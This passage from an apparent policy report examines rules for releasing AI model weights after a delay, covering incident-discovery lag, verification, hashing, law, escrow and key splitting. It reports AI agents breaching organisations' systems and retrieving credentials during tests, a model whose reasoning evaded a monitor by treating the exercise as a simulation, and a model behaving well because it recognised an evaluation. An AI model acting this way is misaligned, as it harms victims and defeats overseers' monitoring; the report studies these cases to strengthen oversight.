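Anthropic had the evidence throughout the delay, but nobody looked at it for most of that time. The company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three breaches by the next day. It began the review because OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which had also prompted OpenAI's own review. Without that attack, the delays would probably have been longer. The table also omits any incidents still undiscovered, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

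Even a determined search can miss incidents. In July, Anthropic overlooked the January breach because its AI-driven search missed a set of relevant transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found no further case of similar severity. The company also tested new monitors that examine a model's reasoning after the fact. They caught the other breaches but would have missed the one by Claude Mythos 5, which worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the exercise as a simulation. A monitor's average detection rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well it catches the worst incidents.

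A developer can't count on victims to notice incidents that it misses. O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the organisations had not noticed the intrusions. The Australian government's systems also failed to detect the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

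Working out what happened takes more time. On 10 September, OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) shows that by the end of the month, OpenAI's list of what the model had retrieved included credentials. The same review found that OpenAI agents had used an exposed key to query a health department's system in the state of Victoria, and OpenAI could not say how much of the information involved was meant to be accessible. In July, Anthropic described its first three breaches as closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' own behaviour. Six weeks later, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A rule that exempted operational failures would not have counted those breaches against the record in July,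 but would have counted them in September.

### Deriving the waiting period

Because of these delays, the developer should wait between the end of the observation period and the decision. Suppose that the time to discover an incident varies randomly around an average of m months, with the same chance of discovery every day. An incident on the last day of observation then has a chance of 1 − e^(−w/m) of coming to light within a wait of w months. Incidents from earlier in the period have had more time. If they occur evenly over an observation period of T months, the share that the developer will have found by the decision, out of all those it would ever find, is

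**S = 1 − (m/T) × e^(−w/m) × (1 − e^(−T/m))**

The three delays in the table average roughly four months, using the midpoint of each range. This is a very small sample, and delays in hosted use could be shorter or longer, because providers watch their public services more closely than these tests but also have far more activity to search. With m at four months and an observation period of six months, the formula gives the results below. The last column shows the upper bound after a million clean sessions, assuming monitoring would eventually catch half of all incidents.

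| Wait after observation ends | Share found by then | Upper bound per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 12.4 |
| Three months | 76% | 7.9 |
| Six months | 88% | 6.8 |
| Twelve months | 97% | 6.2 |

Waiting six months nearly halves the bound, but waiting another six months lowers it by less than a tenth. On these assumptions, six months is a reasonable wait, and a developer that wants more assurance should improve its monitoring rather than wait longer.

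Searching the logs can also replace much of the wait. If regular searches cut the average delay from four months to one, waiting one month would bring the share found to 94%. Waiting may achieve very little if nobody searches. The rule should require at least one full search after observation ends, and the developer must keep its logs until the decision. The decision should be postponed if an investigation is still open, since the incident may turn out to be worse than it first seemed.

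For a large service, most of the lag will be the wait for incidents to come to light, because a service with 100 million sessions a month reaches a million in about seven hours. A small developer may need a year to reach a million, and by then most incidents from its early months will be known.

A simple version of this condition counts incidents of any age, but only sessions that are at least six months old. Recent use then can't improve the record until its incidents have had time to surface.

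### How a developer can keep the record clean

Poor monitoring is the easiest way to get a clean record. If the true rate is 10 incidents per million sessions, a developer that catches half of them has less than a 1% chance of recording none in a million sessions. If it catches one in twenty, the chance is 61%. Including d in the formula removes this advantage, as long as someone other than the developer measures d.

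A developer could also keep its record clean by defining incidents narrowly. It could count only "confirmed" incidents and leave suspected ones unconfirmed indefinitely, or count only those in which a court found someone guilty. It could treat a hundred fraudulent accounts as one incident because one person ran them all. The rule should set a deadline for resolving each suspected incident, measured from when the developer first suspects it, and count the incident if it is still unresolved by then.

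A developer can also keep the record clean by restricting use. It can launch to a few trusted customers, or leave out countries where abuse is common. It can make the hosted model refuse every question about computer security, but then a year without a hacking incident provides no evidence about the risk of hacking. If someone removed those refusals from the published weights, the model's hacking ability would be in public use for the first time. Only sessions in which the model attempted the relevant kind of work should count towards n.

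Victims are often unaware of an incident, so the developer may be the only party that knows about it and can choose not to report it. Detecting this requires outside access to the logs. Concealing an incident should also carry a larger penalty than reporting one. For example, a reported incident could mean 60% more hosted use is required, delaying release by a few months, while a concealed incident, if discovered, would end eligibility.

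A developer reluctant to release the weights has the opposite incentive and could classify trivial events as severe. A competitor might also deliberately abuse the hosted model to prevent the release. Staged abuse that succeeds is evidence of what the model can do, but not of how often real users cause harm, so the rule should treat it as a capability test result rather than count it as an incident.

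A clause that includes these precautions might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

> The hosted-record condition is met when the 95% upper bound on the incident rate for version 2.0 is below one per million relevant sessions. The calculation counts every incident since launch but only sessions at least six months old. It accounts for missed incidents using the share of staged incidents that were detected in the verifier's tests. At least half of the sessions must come from accounts available to any member of the public. The developer may restart the count once, and only after repairing the weights it will publish. Eligibility ends if a severe incident occurs or if the developer knows of any incident for more than seven days without telling the verifier.

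### Why the record works better as a veto

Good behaviour in hosted use doesn't show what a model can do after its weights are modified. The published version of gpt-oss refused OpenAI's questions about biological threats, so it could have been hosted for years without an incident in biology, regardless of what a modified copy could do.

A bad record is much stronger evidence than a clean one. If people caused severe harm with a model despite filters, monitoring and the threat of losing their accounts, they could do at least as much harm with an unrestricted copy. A severe incident can therefore be enough to justify keeping the weights closed, whereas a clean record would have to be combined with tests of modified versions to justify opening them. If open models need lower limits than hosted ones, as Tse and colleagues recommend, a rate of abuse that is tolerable on a hosted service may be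 too high for open weights.

The logs are also useful whether or not the record is clean. They contain the requests people made when they tried to misuse the model, including methods the developer had not thought of. OpenAI wrote that several years of hosting GPT-3 taught it about patterns of misuse. A developer can turn the logged requests into tests and run them on a copy of the weights with the safeguards removed, which is much closer to conditions after release than hosted use is.

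## Independent verification before release

The developer owns the logs behind a hosted record and much of the other evidence for opening a model. It also has a stake in the result, so a rule can assign the checking to a verifier. How much the verifier needs to see depends on the trigger.

| Trigger | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Is public information enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | The date the period began and the version it covers | Anyone, if the period starts with public access; otherwise the developer | Yes, if it starts with public access |
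| Successor | Results for both models under the same conditions, and proof that customers can buy the newer one | Anyone who can use both; only the developer once it withdraws the older one | Yes, while both are on sale |
| Catch-up | Results for modified versions of the open model and the withheld one | Anyone for the open model; the developer for the withheld one | For half of the comparison |
| Hosted record | Session counts, incidents, results of staged incidents, and the logs behind them | The developer, and sometimes victims | No |

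Whichever trigger applies, the verifier also has to know what people could do with the weights after modifying them. Until the weights are published, only the developer can give anyone the access needed to find out.

The work has a natural order:

1. Fix the claim in writing.
2. Obtain access to the model, the records and the staff.
3. Confirm the identity of the model.
4. Repeat the decisive tests and audit the others.
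5. Report doubts, including anything left untested.
6. Sign off or refuse before the developer publishes.

### The claim and the access

A verifier can check a claim such as "after $1 million of further training, these weights complete fewer than 30% of the hacking tasks in the annex", because it specifies the weights, the attacker's budget, the test and the limit. The claim that a model is "safe to open" is too vague to verify. The developer should commit to the limit before testing starts and explain to the verifier why it chose that limit. METR could review OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss but not its final judgement, because METR did not have OpenAI's biology thresholds.

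An account on the hosted service gives the verifier too little access, because attackers will change the model itself. Tse and colleagues therefore call for audits with full access to the model's weights and internal states. They report that researchers defeated the best methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. A verifier who could only send questions would have found a model that seemed to lack that knowledge. The verifier therefore needs permission to retrain the model, compress it and combine it with other tools.

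The verifier also needs records that a developer might not think to offer, most importantly a list of every test the developer ran, including those it abandoned. It needs to know what further training the model has had since each test. The verifier can work on the developer's premises to protect the weights from theft, but it then has to trust that the developer's machines load the right files.

### Matching the tested model to the published one

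*Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) recounts that, for the April 2025 release of Llama 4, Meta tuned particular versions to do well on prominent benchmarks, reported their results and then released different models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the company had "fudged" the results a little. Those results measured performance, but the same substitution in a safety test would leave the public with a model that nobody had tested.

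A cryptographic hash can prevent a dishonest developer from swapping model files unnoticed. It is a short number calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives an unrelated one. The developer would have to prepare two models with the same hash, which would take about 2^128 attempts with the best known general method, or roughly ten billion years at 10^21 attempts a second.

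A large model comes in many files, so the verifier makes a list of their hashes and then hashes the list. Besides the weights, the list should include the settings file and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads, because changes to either can alter the model's answers. The developer can publish the hash of the list months before the weights, since nobody can recover the weights from a 64-character hash. If it does so on the first day of hosted access, anyone can later check whether the opened weights are the ones it had at launch.

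A matching hash proves that two sets of files are identical, but not that the developer's service was running those files. This matters for a hosted-record trigger because the record belongs to whatever model customers used. To check, the verifier can run the same few thousand prompts on the hashed files and on the hosted service, and compare the probabilities each assigns to the next token. Differences in hardware cause slight variations, while further training usually causes larger, systematic ones. The prompts should go through ordinary customer accounts, since the developer could otherwise send the verifier's requests to a special copy. The verifier also needs to know about any filters and hidden instructions on the service, because they can affect the answers.

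Any training after a test means that the test no longer covers the released weights, even if the training is only meant to make the model safer. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing SiliconANGLE, reports that the extra safety training for Muse Spark Open started from Muse Spark 1.2. The two models' hashes must therefore differ, and a test of version 1.2 does not cover the open model.

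The older results still have some value. If testers removed the refusals from version 1.2 and measured its hacking ability, they have a rough estimate of the hacking ability someone could get from the open model by undoing the extra training. The estimate is rough because training can have side effects. Results about safeguards apply much less to the open model, since Meta changed the safeguards. Tse and colleagues advise retesting after a change of release mode, and their advice also covers any material change in training.

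Compressing the weights also changes the hash. Meta promotes Muse Spark Open as a model that runs on two Mac Studio computers, which together have up to 1,024 gigabytes of memory. Its 816 billion weights would take up 1,632 gigabytes in the common two-byte format, which is too much, but they would fit at one byte each. Mac users therefore need a copy with about one byte per weight or less, and a verifier who tested only a two-byte version would have to check the smaller copy separately. The list of hashes should cover every version the developer publishes, and the files on all four download services that Meta used should match the list.

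Testing an unfinished model causes a similar problem, because the public will download a different version. Zuckerberg wants laboratories to share intermediate training checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) with the government so that testing can begin early, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. Early testing can find problems while they are still easy to fix, but the verifier has to repeat the decisive tests on the finished model.

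The safest sequence is to finish all training, freeze the files, hash them and only then begin the final tests. If the tests reveal a fault, repairing it creates a new version and the affected tests start again. After approval, the developer can upload the files to a private page on a site such as Hugging Face. The verifier downloads them and compares the hashes, and the developer then makes the same page public.

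### Repeating tests, reporting doubts and signing off

A safety test that outsiders designed is not necessarily independent if the developer runs it. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta's own scientists ran PropensityBench, a safety benchmark developed by researchers at the university and the company Scale AI, on the first Muse Spark before its launch in April 2026. Using an existing benchmark prevents a developer from inventing an easy test, but the developer still controls the settings and decides which results to report. PropensityBench also wasn't fully independent of Meta, which, Williams notes, had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work.

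A verifier rarely has time to repeat every test. It can ask for all the results first and then choose at random which tests to repeat. Suppose 5 of a developer's 50 results are wrong. If the verifier repeats 10 tests, it has about a 69% chance of including at least one wrong result, and if it repeats 20, the chance is 93%. If only one result is wrong, repeating 10 tests gives a 20% chance of including it. The verifier should therefore repeat every test whose result could by itself decide whether to release the weights, and choose at random from the rest.

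A model that behaves well in a test may not do so after release. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-launch checkpoint of the first Muse Spark and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. It sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. A verifier who sees such reasoning should give less weight to a clean result and consider whether the model might also hide an ability.

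The verifier should report what it tried, what it left out and how sure it is. Tse and colleagues write that estimates of remaining risk are more uncertain for open models than for hosted ones, and that developers should report this uncertainty with their estimates. A specific statement such as "We had no time to test combinations with other models" is more useful to a release committee than a general one about limitations. For each doubt, the verifier should name the test that could resolve it and estimate how long that would take.

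A sign-off could then read:

> The attached list gives the SHA-256 hash of every file the developer may publish. The verifier loaded these files itself and found that claims 1 to 4 hold. It did not test claim 5, for the reasons stated. This approval ends after 60 days, or earlier if any file changes or the developer learns of a severe incident.

The time limit on an approval matters because a new training method or tool can make the same weights more dangerous. Without a limit, a developer could get approval in January and release the weights in December.

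### Muse Spark Open on release day

When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, it said the model had met the release thresholds in its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and reported strong safeguards across the "risk categories measured". For detailed results it sent readers to the model card, a summary page that accompanies the files, and it promised a full evaluation report "soon". It also linked to a report on the methods behind its performance benchmarks, so outsiders could study how Meta had measured the model's usefulness before they could read the full account of its dangers.

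| Question on release day | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|
| Did Meta test these exact files? | Hash the download, though the announcement gave no hash of the tested files for comparison |
| Does the model refuse dangerous requests? | Test it directly |
| Can someone remove the refusals? | Retrain a copy, with enough hardware |
| Did it meet Meta's thresholds? | Compare the model card with the framework, without the full report |
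| Who approved the release? | Nothing, since the announcement named no one |

These checks were extensive, and some would have been impossible with a closed model. But they relied on files that were already public, so no outsider could use the results to stop the release.

A model card may also give only conclusions. In the card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a smaller open model from August, Meta rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. To check that rating, an outsider would need the scores behind it, the limit for "moderate" and the results for a modified copy. If the card for Muse Spark Open gives only ratings, readers will need the full report to answer the main questions.

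Meta's earlier reports can't fill the gap. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) judged the first version's risks acceptable "for release in Meta AI", partly because of safeguards in the service, which don't come with downloaded weights. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again relied on several layers of protection and covers an older version than the one Meta opened.

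It is also hard to tell which thresholds applied. Both reports refer to the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. By October the company was using the name Superintelligence Scaling Framework. An outsider would need to know whether Meta had also changed the thresholds.

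Meta published its 158-page safety report on the first Muse Spark the week after the model launched on 8 April, according to Williams. That model was hosted, so Meta could still have restricted the service if readers had found a serious mistake. But a report published after the weights are released can't affect the decision to release them. It is unclear whether the full report on Muse Spark Open has appeared, and because Meta gave no date for it, readers can't tell whether it is overdue.

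The role of Meta's independent directors is just as unclear. In August Zuckerberg said they would get the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Reporter.gr describes a larger role, in which the board also decides whether each new model meets the criteria. A board that only approves criteria could approve strict ones and never learn that staff had applied them loosely. Meta didn't mention the directors when it announced Muse Spark Open, and it is not known whether they had approved anything by then.

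### Who could do the work

| Verifier | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | What the developer agrees to give | High, especially on security threats | No fee from the developer, but exposed to changes in policy | None by itself in Britain or the United States |
| Private auditor | What the contract allows | Varies by firm and subject | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Only what the contract gives |
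| Embedded evaluator | Broad and continuous | High, if the post attracts good people | Can weaken after months alongside the staff | None, unless the developer grants it |
| Board committee | Can ask for any company record | Usually low on technical matters | Members owe duties to the company | Yes |

Most bodies with the skill to judge a model can't stop its release, and the board, which can, probably couldn't run the tests. A rule can combine their skill with the board's authority by having the board forbid publication until a named outside body has signed off. The directors then don't need to understand every test, but they must refuse to publish without that approval.

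Britain's AISI and the American CAISI have tested open models after publication, but they need the developer's consent to test them beforehand. In June, US officials were urging Meta to submit its models for review. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the only major American developer that had not agreed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already signed agreements with CAISI, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'den Meta'ya yapay zeka baskısı iddiası*. Sabah's *ABD’den Meta’ya denetim baskısı* reported that Meta said it would sign soon, but it is unclear whether it did.

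Even an agreement might not have helped with Muse Spark Open. In August the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, two people told Reuters. If the policy still applies, the government tests models that developers can withdraw but excludes open-weight models, which nobody can recall. A developer that plans to release weights later could still request a test while the model is hosted, but it would have to ask for modified weights to be tested as well as the service.

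Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for months, can see things that an auditor with a two-week contract would miss, such as a team dropping a test after a bad result. They also get to know the people whose work they judge, which could make them less impartial. That risk would be lower if another organisation employed them and moved them on after a year or so.

A board committee's independence depends on who elects the directors. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls a balance of power the foundation of safety, but he controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace its directors. Their approval would mean more if the company had to publish its reasons for removing a director. In September Zuckerberg also supported a varied network of outside advisers and evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*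 (2026). They can improve a decision, but a company can ignore them, so their involvement shouldn't count as a sign-off.

Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive checks, including outside audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones. They recommend standard evaluations for open models that match the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below that level. Most models opened after a delay will be behind the frontier, so they would not need an outside audit. That saves effort, but an older model can still be dangerous. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open models and benefits from light requirements.

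### What the law requires

In the summer of 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no way to verify that developers had put their safety frameworks into practice or that the frameworks worked. Legislators have since addressed part of this problem. For a release rule, it matters whether a law applies when a developer publishes weights, whether an outsider must finish checking first, and whether anyone can stop the release.

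Of California's enacted laws, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to addressing independent verification before release. It requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so the law appears to cover open-weight releases. However, a developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved, and it need only publish a summary of its risk assessment.

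California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal more directly with verification. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over injuries. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification but not required them to obtain it before publishing weights. AB 1405, also in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

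Bills change as they move through a legislature, so a rule writer should check the current text and status of both, and of Illinois's SB 315, before relying on them. The rule writer should look for a requirement to audit a specific model before release. If a law instead requires a yearly audit of a company's procedures, the company could pass without the auditor ever testing the weights it is about to publish.

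The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and TechCentral.ie reports that it can also require assessments before release. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. Its signatories are expected to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Meta has refused to sign the code.

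Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act makes outside approval a general condition for opening weights, so developers that want this condition have to add it to their own release rules.

### Payment, secrecy and deadlines

An auditor who needs the developer's next contract has a reason to approve the release. To reduce this incentive, the developer can pay the full fee to a third party in advance, so that payment doesn't depend on the result, and an outside body can choose the auditor from a list. Grants from a fund that several developers pay into would further reduce the auditor's dependence on any one developer, although the fund could still serve its members' shared interest in easy approvals.

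Letting developers choose their own auditors is dangerous even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a given dangerous model. If their errors are independent, a developer that quietly hires five of them has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval, and it can then publish only the most favourable report. To prevent this, the rule can require the developer to register each audit publicly before it begins and to publish every verdict.

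A verifier shouldn't publish a working attack or instructions for making a pathogen, and a company can reasonably protect its training methods. But the verdict, the hashes and the list of untested claims contain none of this information. The developer may correct factual errors in the report, while the verifier decides what to remove and states the subject of each removal. This would help readers judge cuts like the one METR made to its gpt-oss review.

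Deadlines also limit what a verifier can achieve. OpenAI, for example, set a cut-off of 14 business days for changes to its gpt-oss study. According to Reporter.gr, Zuckerberg has objected to the US government's voluntary 30-day test period because he considers 30 days fairly long at the current pace of AI development. That objection is weaker for a delayed opening, because the model is already on sale and the verifier can do much of its work before the weights are released.

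The verifier's time limit should start when it receives the final files and working access, not when the developer announces the release. If the verifier misses the deadline, the weights should stay closed while a reserve verifier takes over. Otherwise, a developer could get its model released without verification by answering the verifier's questions slowly.

### Wrong approvals, wrong refusals and disagreement

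Because only a wrong approval is permanent, the two errors call for different standards of proof. Let p be the chance that opening the weights would cause serious added harm, A the loss from a wrong approval and R the loss from a wrong refusal. Approval has the lower expected loss when

**p < R/(A + R)**

Suppose that a wrong approval causes a loss of 20 units and that keeping a harmless model closed causes a loss of 1 unit a year. If the verifier refuses now but will know in six months whether the model is harmful, R is 0.5, and it should approve only if p is below about 2.4%. If nobody will learn anything more, the verifier will face the same choice every six months and refuse each time, so R becomes the loss over the model's whole useful life. If that loss is 10 units, the limit on p rises to 33%.

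A strict standard for approval is easiest to defend when a refusal has an end date and someone is running the missing test. The verifier should have positive evidence on every dangerous ability the claim covers before it approves a release. It should be able to refuse without proving that the model is dangerous, but it should name a specific doubt and say how anyone could settle it. If the same doubt remains at the next review, the verifier should have to explain why the test still hasn't been done before refusing again.

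The estimates of A and p will be rough, and two careful verifiers may disagree about them. A release rule must specify in advance what happens if they do. Suppose each verifier wrongly approves a dangerous model 10% of the time and wrongly refuses a harmless one 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for approval | Dangerous model approved | Harmless model refused |
|---|---|---|
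| One verifier | 10% | 20% |
| Both of two must approve | 1% | 36% |
| Either of two may approve | 19% | 4% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 10.4% |

Because releasing weights can't be undone, it makes sense to require approval from both of two verifiers, provided that a refusal leads to another test instead of an indefinite wait. Requiring approval from two of three verifiers is less likely than relying on one to release a dangerous model or block a safe one, but it costs three times as much, and the majority can overrule a specialist who has found something the others didn't look for. If a dissenting verifier names a danger that can be tested, the release should therefore wait until someone has run the test.

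The benefit of a second verifier depends on the two making different mistakes. If they use the same benchmark, prompts and developer instructions, they will probably miss the same things, and the second verdict will add little. One of them should choose its own methods and keep them from the other until both have recorded their verdicts.

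## Making the promise binding

Even after a verifier confirms that a trigger has occurred, the developer can decline to publish the weights. It can also publish them early, before anyone has checked whether the trigger has occurred. Making the promise binding therefore requires both forcing the developer to open the weights once the condition holds and preventing it from doing so earlier. Most of the available mechanisms do only one of these.

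| Device | What makes the developer open | What stops it from opening early | How it can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Embarrassment | Embarrassment | Say nothing more |
| Published policy | Embarrassment, with a text to quote | The same | Rewrite the policy |
| Contract | A partner who can sue | The same partner, if it hears in time | Outlast the partner or renegotiate |
| Licence | Nothing, for a file nobody else has | Nothing | Never publish the file |
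| Third-party custody | The custodian publishes | Nothing, because the developer keeps a copy | Deposit the wrong file |
| Law | Orders and fines | Orders and fines | Move abroad, or get the law changed |

The order is roughly that of strength in the software industry, where a licence is stronger than its row suggests.

A public statement is the weakest way to make the promise binding, as xAI's promise about Grok 3 showed. A published policy at least records the exact wording, but the company can change it, and it may leave out the hardest decisions. Thinking Machines, for example, has not yet decided which changes in a model's capability or accessibility should pause a release. It plans to publish its stop conditions later, so nobody can hold it to them yet.

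A contract gives a named partner the right to enforce the promise in court. A court order against early opening is useless once the weights are online, so the contract should require notice, perhaps 30 days, before any publication. It can also require the developer to deposit money, which the developer loses if it publishes without notice.

Only law can bind a developer without its consent. NTIA's *Policy approaches* lists options for the US government, including banning the wide distribution of some models' weights and mandating staged release. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to publish small "analog" models after a specified lag, with enforcement through existing laws such as the Export Control Reform Act. The requirement would not cover the frontier models' own weights.

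### Software that opens on a date

Software companies have promised delayed releases of this kind for decades. Schoen, Vasile and Fogel surveyed the practice in *Delayed Open Source Publication* (2024), written for the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. They found three types. Some companies open each version after a set time, some open the old version when a new one appears, and some wait for a condition such as funding. The second type, which resembles a successor trigger, has become much less common than the first. They note that companies in the third group do not always open their software as they said they would. Sentry, a software company that uses delayed licences, helped to pay for the survey, though the researchers say it did not influence them.

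The most widely used device is the Business Source Licence, which the database company MariaDB wrote. SPDX's *Business Source License 1.1* gives the standard text, and it works like this:

1. The company publishes the source code on the first day. Anyone may copy and modify it, but using it in production generally requires a paid licence.
2. The company names a Change Date and a Change Licence, which must be an open-source licence compatible with the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL requires people who redistribute modified software to share their source code.
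3. On the Change Date, or on the fourth anniversary of that version's first public distribution if that comes sooner, everyone receives the wider permission automatically.

The company cannot delay opening past the fourth anniversary. In Schoen and colleagues' table of sixteen projects, eight chose a delay of four years and four chose three years. The database DragonflyDB chose five years, but under the standard text its code would open after four. A company also cannot tighten the terms of a version it has already released. MariaDB's *Trust and legal* explains that changes to the limits on use apply only to future versions.

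The Functional Source Licence, which Sentry introduced in November 2023, leaves the company few choices. It bans only competing commercial use, and every version opens after two years. In SPDX's *Functional Source License, Version 1.1, ALv2 Future License*, the company "irrevocably" grants a second, open licence at the outset, which takes effect on the second anniversary of release. Users therefore hold the promised right from the start, and the company does not have to do anything when the date arrives. Sentry chose two years partly to protect users "in the event the driving company drops the ball".

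Ghostscript, a program that processes printed pages, instead relied on people to prepare each free release. From about 1998 its author, L. Peter Deutsch, published new versions under a licence that forbade commercial redistribution, and reissued them under the GPL when they were about a year old. Version 5.10 came out in November 1997 and its free edition in December 1998 (Webster, 1998, *Aladdin Ghostscript 5.10 is released under the GPL*).

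Ghostscript's makers dropped the delay in 2006 and have since released the free and paid versions at the same time. Their customers were paying to avoid the GPL's obligations, and delaying the free version by a year hardly affected their reason to pay. Schoen and colleagues think delayed opening suits fast-moving software, where customers will pay for the latest features. AI models fit that description well, so a developer may lose little by promising to open its older ones.

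### The right to release Qt

The strongest of the software precedents is a contract. Qt is a toolkit for building the windows and buttons of a program, and the free desktop system KDE depends on it. In 1998 KDE's association and Qt's owner, the Norwegian company Trolltech, set up a foundation to keep Qt free. In the KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015), The Qt Company gives the foundation a permanent, irrevocable licence to publish Qt, which the foundation may not use until one of these things happens:

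- twelve months pass without an important release of the free edition;
- twelve months pass after a new version of Qt appears without a matching free edition;
- twelve months pass after the company publishes unfinished work without putting it under the free licences;
- the foundation's board decides unanimously to use the licence.

The foundation must then give at least three months' notice, and it can act only if the problem still exists on the stated date. This gives the owner about fifteen months in total to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the foundation can publish the code under the BSD licence, which lets anyone use it in a closed product. Qt's commercial customers have paid mainly to avoid the obligations of the free licences, so a BSD release would remove much of their reason to pay.

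In the contract, the owner also accepts in advance that money would not make up for a breach, so the foundation can ask a court to order performance. According to KDE, it and the owner each appoint two of the foundation's four board members, and KDE's members decide if the vote is tied. The owner may not sell the copyrights in a way that defeats the agreement unless the buyer signs too. Qt has since passed from Trolltech to Nokia, then to Digia and The Qt Company, and the commitment passed with it. xAI's promise about Grok 3 had no such protection when SpaceX bought the company.

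The foundation had not needed to use its right when Schoen and colleagues wrote, so no court had tested it. The right still gave KDE some leverage. KDE e.V. cited the agreement in *Changes in Qt offering and the KDE Free Qt Foundation* (2020), while talks with the company were under way.

### Why a licence is not enough for weights

In most of these cases the public already has the code, so only the permission changes when the date arrives. But a licence to use weights held on a developer's private servers is useless until the developer releases them.

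For a hosted model, the countdown to open release may never start. The Business Source Licence counts from the first public distribution, and the Functional Source Licence from the day the company makes the software available. A hosted model sends users answers, not weights, so its developer could argue that neither event had happened. The Qt agreement has a similar gap, because its licence covers code that the company has released or published, or that others have contributed. If the company wrote a new version in private and sold it without source code, the foundation could reissue the older code but would not have the new code.

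A developer could follow the approach used in software and publish its weights immediately under a licence that forbids most uses for a year. That might protect revenue, but it would do nothing for safety, because criminals would have the weights from the first day and ignore the licence.

A developer can still fix the terms of a later release by publishing an irrevocable licence on the day hosted access begins, to take effect when the files become public. It could not then add restrictions at release, such as xAI's ban on using Grok 2 to train other large models.

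### Leaving the weights with a custodian

To make sure the weights are released, the developer can place them in escrow with a neutral party. *Safety cases we can check together* suggests escrowing a copy identical to the hosted model, with a reveal schedule fixed in advance. The reveal could come when public models are ahead of the withheld model on every risk that people are tracking.

The custodian could be a foundation like KDE's, a university or a national institute. It needs good security, and it should be paid in advance so that the arrangement continues if the developer goes bankrupt. The developer should deposit the files on the first day of hosted access. The verifier should then load them and compare their hashes with the published list, because otherwise the custodian might store unusable files for a year.

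The custodian needs an instruction it can act on without having to judge whether the model is safe. This could be a signed statement from the verifier that the trigger has occurred, followed by 14 days in which nobody with the power to stop the release does so. The developer's signature should not be necessary, because the arrangement exists for the case in which the developer refuses to release the weights.

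Every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. If a custodian holding the complete file had a 2% chance of having it stolen in a year, a one-year deposit would add about 2 percentage points to the risk of uncontrolled release. For a model that could do serious harm, that added risk may outweigh the benefit of the promise.

Splitting the key reduces the danger. The developer encrypts the weights, gives the encrypted file to the custodian and divides the key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it. If thieves have a 2% chance of getting each share, and the thefts are independent, the chance that they get at least three is about 0.008%, and they would still need the file. The release can also go ahead with two holders absent. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being unavailable on the day, the release fails about 0.9% of the time, compared with 41% if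 all five had to take part. A flaw in software that all the holders use could expose several shares at once, so the holders should use different suppliers.

Tse and colleagues describe a way to watermark weights that lets people identify a copy even after it has been modified. A distinct mark in the custodian's copy would show that it was the source of a leak, but could not undo the leak. The marked copy would need its own entry in the list of hashes.

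*Proof of retention* describes an alternative that creates no new copy. The developer registers a fingerprint of the file and periodically posts a short mathematical proof that it still holds a matching file. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the file's contents. An auditor has to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the real model, because a company could otherwise register a file full of zeros. The post is about preserving retired models, and estimates that storing one would cost about $10,000 over thirty years. Under a release rule, these proofs would prevent a developer from claiming that it had lost the weights, but would not make it hand them over.

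Neither method prevents early opening, because the developer needs its own copy of the weights to run the hosted service and can upload that copy at any time. Only a contract or law with a large enough penalty can deter it from doing so.

### Locking the file until a date

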